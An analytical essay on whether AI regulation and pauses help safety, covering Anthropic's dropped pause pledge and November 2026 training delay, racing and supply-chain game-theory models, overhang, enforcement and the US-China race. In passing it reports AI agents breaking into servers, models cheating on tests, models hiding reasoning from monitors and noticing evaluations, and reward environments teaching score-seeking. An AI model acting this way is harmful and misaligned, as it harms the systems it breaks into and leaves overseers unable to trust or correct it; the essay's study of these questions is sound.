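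Fixed costs burden small firms whether or not they are careful, so the differential effect depends on whether small firms tend to be more or less careful than large ones. Keeping out reckless newcomers would be an advantage, but high fixed costs might also have kept out Anthropic, which was once a small newcomer and now has the strongest reputation for caution. Lawmakers can avoid most of the problem by exempting small developers, as Anthropic recommends, at least until a small developer can build something dangerous.

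The LessWrong post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, describes several ways regulation could backfire. In one, the rules direct safety work at the wrong problems, which would hurt careful developers more because a company with no safety team has no safety work to misdirect. 1a3orn also expected regulation to favour work that officials find easy to understand, drive developers out of the regulator's reach, and strengthen the companies that push capabilities hardest. These are scenarios rather than observations, and the disclosure laws that US states have passed so far probably require too little to test them.

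### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The framework defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

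Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but anyone who acts alone loses. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety work. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

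The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Stronger measures are now only recommendations for the industry. For example, once a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, the policy recommends security good enough to stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing it. Anthropic will follow the recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

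The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would pause, but dropping the promise still concerned them. Breaking a public promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, so without the promise the company is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. Other companies could now cite Anthropic when they weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund also thought that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. On balance, they still preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

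Anthropic's reasoning requires that its own AI would be considerably safer than its rivals'. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated this with numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and 60% when another company does, Anthropic would lower that chance by stopping alone.

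The loss from stopping depends on how likely Anthropic is to finish first if it keeps going. If it is certain to finish first, stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. If it has one chance in three, stopping lowers the chance only from about 67% to 60%. In that case, a pause would make up for the loss if it alarmed governments or rivals enough to raise the rivals' chance of a good outcome by seven points. Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate how strong this signal would be. Any developer that believes it is more responsible than its competitors can use the same reasoning, and most developers probably believe this.

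### The delays of autumn 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down without its rivals. On November 30 Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes some of the work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Before it uses a major new training method, it now also assesses whether the method is safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting model.

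This is compatible with the February policy if the delay is short enough for Anthropic to stay close to the lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. In effect, Anthropic is willing to lose part of its lead for the sake of safety, but not all of it.

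Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The first reason concerns who gets ahead, so it would disappear if everyone paused. The other two would count against even a worldwide pause. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Until Amodei answers, it is hard to tell how much of his opposition depends on the differential effect.

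Besides the September pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. OpenAI says it wants shared safety standards partly because it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable ones.

Critics doubted how much either company had given up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. In October, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and Fable 5.2 in November. Archimedes, a commenter on LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining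 one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evidence that a delay happened is therefore fairly good, but we have only Anthropic's word for how long it lasted. Siddiqui was similarly sceptical about OpenAI, which was short of computing power when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause. Heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, since it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

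Neither company has published a figure for how far its delay set it back. The best indication comes from Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the November delay was announced, although the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

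The race formula gives a rough estimate of how much such delays lower the chance that a careful developer finishes first. If all careful developers lost six weeks every year and no careless ones did, the careful ones would work about 11.5% slower, and an even chance would drop to about 47%, the same as in the example with the 25% rule. The security work and extra alignment research may be worth that loss. Losing four months every year would lower the chance to 40%.

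Competition can also shorten a delay. Within days of Amodei publishing his September essay, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra, The Standard reported, citing three people familiar with the matter. This makes Anthropic look less sincere, but it also supports the company's claim that developers find it hard to slow down alone.

### A model of racing developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used game theory to work out when regulation improves a race of this kind. In their model, pairs of developers race towards a large prize, called AI supremacy, and each developer can work safely or unsafely. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing extra and moves at a higher speed s, but suffers a disaster with probability p and then loses everything it has earned. In each round, the two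 also share a small benefit b in proportion to their speeds. Regulation is a chance that somebody discovers the unsafe work in a given round, and the unsafe developer then earns nothing from that round.

Han and colleagues modeled a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. A developer can always work safely, never work safely, or start safely and then copy what its rival did in the previous round. The third strategy resembles Anthropic's offer to follow its recommendations for the industry if other developers do. The researchers calculated which strategies become common in the long run.

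In one of their examples, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the race takes a safe developer 100 rounds, and the prize is 10,000. The benefit is 4 per round, the cost of safety is 1, and the chance of discovery is 50% per round. The payoff formulas then give these average payoffs per round:

| Chance of disaster for unsafe work | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe developer facing a safe one | Safe developer facing an unsafe one |
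|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.2 | 121 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |

When unsafe work carries a 60% risk of disaster, two developers would both be better off if both worked safely. But each gains by working unsafely, whatever the other does, so most end up doing so. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and regulation helps there. At a 90% risk, most developers work safely without regulation because disaster is so likely. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so forcing both to work safely would lower their payoffs.

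When the prize is close, the benefits in each round hardly matter, so the boundaries can be estimated from the prize alone. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones reach it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both being safe is therefore better if 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. Safe work becomes the norm if it does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so it expects 3s(1 − p) times as much as the safe developer. Safe work therefore spreads if p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the dilemma zone between these two thresholds runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of disaster.

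When more than two developers race, as the serious competitors in frontier AI do, the dilemma zone grows because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. The range of risks at which everyone works safely without regulation disappears. Developers who copy their rivals don't change the boundaries in a short race, so the model gives little reason to hope that conditional promises like Anthropic's will be enough.

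If the prize is very far away, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, and developers mostly work safely. Han and colleagues find that monitoring can then be excessive, because at some low levels of risk the developers as a group would earn more if they took more risks.

These results depend on several assumptions. The model measures success by the developers' average payoff, and an unsafe developer loses what it has earned if a disaster happens. Han and colleagues also studied disasters in which the racing developers share the losses, and found the same results for short races. The payoffs leave out effects on anyone outside the race. The model can therefore treat a 20% risk of disaster as acceptable, which is reasonable if a disaster means a ruined company but absurd if it means human extinction.

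Regulation is also weak in the model by design. If inspectors catch an unsafe developer, it loses its income for the round but stays in the race for the prize. At a 60% risk of disaster, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival would earn 60 even if inspectors caught it every time, compared with 51 if both worked safely. A regulator that could disqualify unsafe developers would be much more effective. Safe developers in the model never suffer a disaster or lose time to inspections, so this kind of regulation cannot slow careful developers more than careless ones.

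### A model of weak safety standards

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed how a safety rule can make a product less safe even if everyone obeys it. In their model, two players work on the same product one after the other. A generalist, such as the developer of a large language model, invests in the product's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, can then add to both. The product earns more revenue the better it performs and the safer it is, and the players share the revenue. Each player's payoff is its share minus the cost of its own investment, and that cost rises with the square of the investment. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, or both.

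In the simplest case, the players split the revenue equally, and each unit of safety or performance brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, each player adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product ends up with 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which it already exceeds. The generalist knows that the specialist must meet this minimum in any case, so it invests nothing in safety, leaves the specialist to meet the minimum alone, and still collects half the revenue. The generalist's payoff from the safety part of the business rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a lower one has no effect. A minimum of 0.6 for the specialist alone would raise safety to 0.6, even though the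 generalist still wouldn't contribute.

Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum for the specialist alone backfires in every game with this kind of cost in which both players would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. They found no backfiring when they regulated only the generalist. In their simulations, letting the players bargain over the revenue split did not prevent backfiring.

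Rules for both players can leave everyone better off. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles, and each player's payoff from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each player was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rules provide that assurance. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument for rules that bind all frontier developers.

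The main lesson for restrictions on AI is that a rule for one company can change what another does. But the result depends on the specialist being able to add safety that the generalist leaves out. A hospital supplier could plausibly do this to prevent bad medical advice, but it can't repair a frontier model that is trying to deceive its makers, and a dangerous model might escape before any specialist receives it. In the theoretical model, safety is also a feature that customers pay for, so the result fits ordinary product failures better than catastrophes that mostly harm people other than the customers.

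Laufer and colleagues study companies that cooperate in a supply chain to make one product, while Han and colleagues study rivals. Neither model includes developers who hide their work, work that moves to places without regulation, or safety research that takes time. In both models, a regulator also cannot bind careful developers more tightly than careless ones, which is the problem with unequal compliance shares.

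The rule from the start of this section slows careful developers by 20% and careless ones by 10%. If they are the safe and unsafe developers in the racing model, and the prize is close, the rule makes unsafe developers about 1.69 times as fast as safe ones, up from 1.5 times. The dilemma zone moves from risks of 33–78% to risks of 41–80%. Most developers would then work safely of their own accord only if they faced a risk of at least 80%, instead of 78%. The effect is small because the rule is mild. A ban with the same compliance shares would make unsafe developers 4.5 times as fast as safe ones and raise the threshold to about 93%.

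## Whether slowing everyone equally helps safety

If a restriction slowed every developer by the same fraction, careful projects would be as likely to finish first as before, but every project would take longer. Any safety benefit would then depend on whether safety research gained more from the extra time than other AI research did.

### Serial and parallel research

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that slower economic growth would improve the odds of Friendly AI, even though it would slow work on both friendly and unfriendly AI. He worried most about Friendly AI's "serial research depth", the number of steps that researchers must take one after another. He thought Friendly AI needed mathematics and insight, whereas people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. Extra people and money would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more. So would extra computing power, since unfriendly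 AI could make better use of brute force. He wished for a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 instead of 2035.

Suppose safety research requires six years of steps that must be done in order, plus 400 researcher-years of work that any number of people can share. Capability research requires only one year of sequential steps but 900 researcher-years of shareable work. With N researchers in each field, safety research takes 6 + 400/N years and capability research takes 1 + 900/N years.

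| Researchers in each field | Safety research takes | Capability research takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 years | 19 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 200 | 8 years | 5.5 years |

With 100 researchers each, safety and capabilities research finish at the same time. If both teams double in size, capabilities research finishes two and a half years before safety research, and if both halve, safety research finishes first by five years.

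But this works only if the slowdown takes away people, money or chips. A rule that made every step take twice as long, say by requiring a permit for each experiment, would turn 10 years each into 20 years each. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a slowdown which doesn't change the proportions of work only delays the outcome. Another commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky had the two fields backwards, because chip research already had so much money that more would hardly speed it up, while research on Friendly AI had so little that it was probably far from that point.

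Katja Grace, who later led the research project AI Impacts, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each researcher gets more done in a working life, so one person can do in sequence what would otherwise take several people, each starting out ignorant. Growth therefore makes research less parallel. Grace compared this to slowing down time, because people with robotic cars have more hours to think. In the example, growth of this kind would shorten the six sequential years too. Her point is right for growth that makes each researcher more productive, but it doesn't apply to growth that mainly brings more people and chips into AI, and the field has had a great deal of that kind since 2013.

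### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument needed too many doubtful steps to be true. These included the claims that the long-term future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI and that Friendly AI depends on insights people can reach only in sequence. Christiano listed five steps, saw no way to defend a probability above one half for any of them, and put the probability that all five were true below 1%. Even if they were all true, he thought the harm from growth would be small.

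Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look impossible by this method. A critic could list everything that supposedly had to go right for a moon landing, leave out the alternative routes, and multiply the probabilities to get a number close to zero. Yudkowsky merged or dismissed some of Christiano's steps and gave the others odds of between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in his favour. Multiplied together, these give a probability between a half and two thirds.

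Christiano answered that events with that many necessary steps usually were unlikely beforehand. He also argued in favor of growth, which he said speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do, such as improving education and government, but speeds up wars and accidents less, and ageing and natural disasters not at all. He doubted that having more people work on a problem would make it harder to understand in time, since people don't expect a dam to become more dangerous when more engineers work on it.

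His case for growth is the stronger part of his objection, but it applies much less to a restriction on AI than to a recession. A recession slows schools, hospitals and diplomacy along with AI research. A limit on training runs has little effect on them beyond the loss of the help that better AI would have given them.

Delay also postpones the help that safe advanced AI could give against other risks. Nick Beckstead tried to estimate this loss in *Differential technological development*, written in 2015 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He used figures from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would end those risks, so each year of delay adds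 0.16 points of risk. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each year of delay removes only 0.125 points, and total risk rises slightly. If ten years were enough, each year would remove 0.25 points, and total risk would fall.

For someone who thinks AI is three times as dangerous as everything else combined, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.4% of its size. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates and called the net effect unclear. But most people who want a slowdown today put the risk from AI far above 5%, and with their estimates, his model implies that delay is worthwhile unless an extra year of safety research achieves almost nothing.

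### The 2013 argument after thirteen years

Yudkowsky expected people to make AI safe by working out how a system can rewrite itself without changing its goals. That expectation has held up poorly, because most safety research now consists of experiments on trained models, and these experiments use a lot of computing power.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), safety work received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development in one week of July 2026. That share is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that safety needs less brute-force computing, but also with Anthropic giving its safety researchers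 too little computing power.

Anthropic also counted more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Work shared among that many agents is highly parallel, so they favour the field whose work is easier to divide. Each agent also completes a single step much faster than a person, which is closer to Grace's idea of growth. AI labour therefore shortens both the serial and the parallel parts of research, though how much it does so in each field is an open question.

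The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. The evaluators had unusual access to internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. However, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, to messy ones.

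Yudkowsky's conclusion, if limited in this way, has a better argument behind it now than in 2013. Much capability research aims at scores that a computer can check. Much safety research tries to find out whether a model would behave badly in situations nobody has thought of, and no program can grade the answer. Limiting the use of AI to build better AI would then slow capability research more than safety research, even if the limit were the same for everyone. This is only a reasonable guess, because METR didn't compare the two kinds of research.

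### Safety research on older models

In a 2023 online debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that pausing AI would make things worse. Her first reason was that safety research needs feedback. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they have to observe its failures and correct them. A pause then would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

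She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an earlier "pause". Safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and MIRI, the leading group, later admitted that its efforts had failed. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, since MIRI was doing the serial, mathematical work that he wanted more time for. But the field was tiny then, so its failure is weak evidence about what a larger one could do with extra years.

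Safety researchers have since made discoveries that they could not have made by studying GPT-4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledged in December 2026 that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. He also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling, when told to, what its written reasoning shows. Developers rely on that written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so this is among the year's more important safety findings, and it required a frontier model.

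Some recent safety findings didn't require the newest models. PropensityBench, for example, tested models that developers have since replaced and found that pressure makes agents misbehave. And hidden reasoning is a danger only once somebody builds a model that reasons that way. If a pause in 2023 had held, nobody would have needed to study the reasoning of Mythos 5.1. Belrose's argument is therefore strongest for a pause that ends, or that some developers evade, before researchers have learned enough from the weaker models.

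The argument is also weaker now because researchers can study many more kinds of misbehavior in today's models. She wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and took this as a sign that alignment was going well. GPT-4's apparent alignment has been a poor guide to later models, given the break-ins of July 2026 and the cheating that Gray Swan measured.

Her related "white box" argument has held up even worse. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, so she expected training to remove any secret plan, because such plans don't help a model earn human approval. But training removes whatever lowers the score, and a plan to cheat can raise it. Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can directly teach agents to seek high scores or pursue the wrong aims.

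Kaplan's data do include one encouraging sign for Belrose. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which might explain some of the improvement.

### Overhang

Belrose's second objection was overhang, the unused computing power or ideas that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. She noted that most proposals for a pause did not restrict chip development. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, AI training would be 16 times cheaper after a ten-year pause and 256 times cheaper after twenty. If models improve gradually, researchers can use well-tested ones to help align the next generation,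 but they can't do this if capabilities jump suddenly. Belrose attributed almost all of the risk from misaligned AI to such jumps.

Overhangs happen even without a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the AI boom partly to one. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already digital. The world's AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. Belrose's figure implies only about 32% more computing power per dollar after a one-year pause, but if companies kept building data centres at the recent pace during that year, they would end it with about five times as much total computing power. Investors would be unlikely to fund this construction if they expected a ten-year ban, so this kind of overhang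 is mainly a problem for short pauses.

Ideas can also accumulate during a slowdown. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much computing power past improvements in methods had needed. Half of them could still have been developed under a limit of either eight H100 chips or the computing power used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study had found a factor of three a year for 2012 to 2023. Some ideas would still have to wait for more computing power, however. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that the most powerful methods used by the Chinese company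 DeepSeek work best at large scale.

The years after GPT-4 provide a rough test, because developers stopped making their training runs much larger. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used ten times as much computing power as the models before it. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* found that every frontier model then available, except Grok 3, had a training budget similar to GPT-4's or smaller. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, partly because keeping to the old trend would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

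Capabilities kept improving throughout, as developers found they could get much more out of a model in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index.

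OpenAI did release one model with a much larger pretraining run during the lull, GPT-4.5. It had a clearly lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with o3's 149. The extra computing power didn't cause a jump, although it might have if OpenAI had also given GPT-4.5 as much reinforcement learning as o3.

All this weakens the case for a pause that stops only large training runs, but for a different reason from Belrose's. Progress would continue in other ways during the pause, so the slowdown would be smaller, and so would the jump at the end. A restriction that also covered reinforcement learning and research on methods would slow AI much more, but would leave a larger stock of unused chips when it ended.

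Belrose also believed that AI would advance gradually unless a pause disrupted it, because each increase in computing power gives diminishing returns. Progress has since sped up without a pause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at between 1.3 and 3 times and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. METR was also confident that growth in training compute was not the cause. A doubled pace is still far from an overnight jump, but Belrose's argument depends on progress being gradual by default, and that claim is now much harder to defend.

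### Research driven underground

Belrose's third objection was that a realistic pause would not be global and would move research to places with less interest in safety. She expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers to join companies in countries that had not paused, and legal laboratories to exploit the definition of a "frontier" model.

The last prediction looks sound. A limit based on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Whether illegal laboratories could do frontier work depends on how much computing power it takes, which is less than most people thought. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad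 news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have needed more.

A training run of 10^26 operations is still too big to hide in a warehouse. It would take about 39,000 H100 chips running at a third of their top speed for three months, and the chips would cost around $1.2 billion. But if a pause stopped large training runs while research on methods continued at the lower of MIRI's rates, matching the same model would take about 2,400 chips after one year and 150 after two, and those 150 would cost about $5 million. MIRI's rate describes how fast developers catch up with abilities that others have already demonstrated, at a time when they could learn from one another's work, so a pause would probably slow it. Even at the older rate of threefold a year, matching the model would take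 only about 4,300 chips after two years.

Belrose was right, then, that a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. She put this down to cheaper chips, but better methods now matter far more. Her expectation that research would move abroad to countries eager to overtake the leader assumes that they could do so without the leader's help. That is doubtful for China, whose developers would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7 if they could not learn from American models, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

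### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett, in the same debate, worried less about a short pause than about one that nobody could end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958 became a treaty, and Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent exit.

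Barnett thought people would tend to keep extending a pause on AI. If developers must prove that a system is safe, they may fail for decades, because a model might hide its intentions. The longer the pause lasts, the more people would also fear overhang, a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, which gives them another reason to extend it.

Barnett also argued that such a pause would be hard to enforce. Governments can't stop one another from becoming tax havens, and the rewards of breaking an AI ban would be far greater. As training came to need less computing power, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers and suppress research papers, and he feared that only a global police state could manage this. He used an estimate from computer vision that better methods halve the computing power needed every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. If MIRI's figures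 are roughly right, he greatly underestimated the problem, which makes his argument stronger.

Some of his other claims have held up less well. He expected every relevant country to regulate AI and monitor its training without a push from people worried about the distant future, but Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. He also thought the existing arguments for catastrophe were abstract and detached from evidence about real systems. Since then, a swarm of AI agents has broken into another company's servers. This is the kind of evidence he asked for, though it falls well short of evidence for extinction.

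Barnett's fear of an endless pause remains untested, because no government has imposed even a short one. The objection is also weaker for anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if it were clearly imminent.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) answered some of these objections before Belrose and Barnett wrote. She found it odd that people who hoped to design a perfectly good, godlike machine thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She had no firm view on any particular measure, but thought the first guess about slowing AI should be a strong "probably".

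She argued that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning, even though no treaty coordinates them. Economic pressure is also weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

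Grace also noticed that people often treat every force as either zero or infinite. If a pause can't last forever, they assume it gains no time at all, and if a rule misses one dangerous project, they call it worthless. This is a good criticism of the argument that a pause is pointless if some developers evade it, though evasion can make a pause harmful if it lets careless developers take the lead. She suggested modest measures, such as companies agreeing in advance when to pause, researchers declining to work on dangerous systems, and funders moving money to safer work.

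Several of these have now happened on a small scale. Her claim about economic pressure looks weaker, because the companies that say they want to slow down are still racing. METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated during the weeks Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run shows the appeal and the limits of what she proposed. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). New methods can therefore accumulate until pretraining starts in January, as Belrose would expect, though six weeks allows only a small overhang. Six weeks is also far too short for the serial research Yudkowsky had in mind, so most of the benefit will have to come from the staff Anthropic has moved to safety work.

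## If one country slows down and another does not

The most common American argument against regulating AI is that it would hand the lead to China. David Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts part of this argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

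In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, set out what the claim depends on. The main questions are these:

- How much would the rule slow US developers, beyond what they already do voluntarily?
- Would China follow the rule, or could the United States enforce it abroad?
- How much does US progress feed Chinese progress?
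- How far behind is China, and how quickly could it catch up with the chips it can get?
- How much safer are US developers, and how much worse would it be for China to control powerful AI?
- Could a US developer escape the rule by moving abroad?

The objection doesn't apply equally to every rule. Stein-Perlman thought the government could collect incident reports and clarify who is liable for harm without slowing anyone, and could slow foreign developers by restricting the publication of research and model weights. But a rule that only requires what developers already do would barely slow them or improve safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, a tiny effect compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. The objection is much more serious for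 rules meant to slow frontier development.

In 2023, Stein-Perlman guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading US developers much. He said he would reconsider if foreign developers turned out to be further behind than he believed, or the US leaders less safe relative to them.

### Whether American developers are more careful

People who make this claim usually assume that the careful developers are American. Stein-Perlman's impression was that leading US developers were "a lot" safer than leading Chinese ones, and there is some evidence for this. According to ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. Most Chinese developers also let anyone download their best models, and nobody can recall a model after that. Anthropic, which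 competes with Chinese companies, complains that they release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse.

American developers' safety record looked worse in 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. Chinese developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, so the public record isn't enough to tell which country's developers are safer. Developers within the United States also differ widely, as Gray Swan's cheating figures for xAI's and OpenAI's models show.

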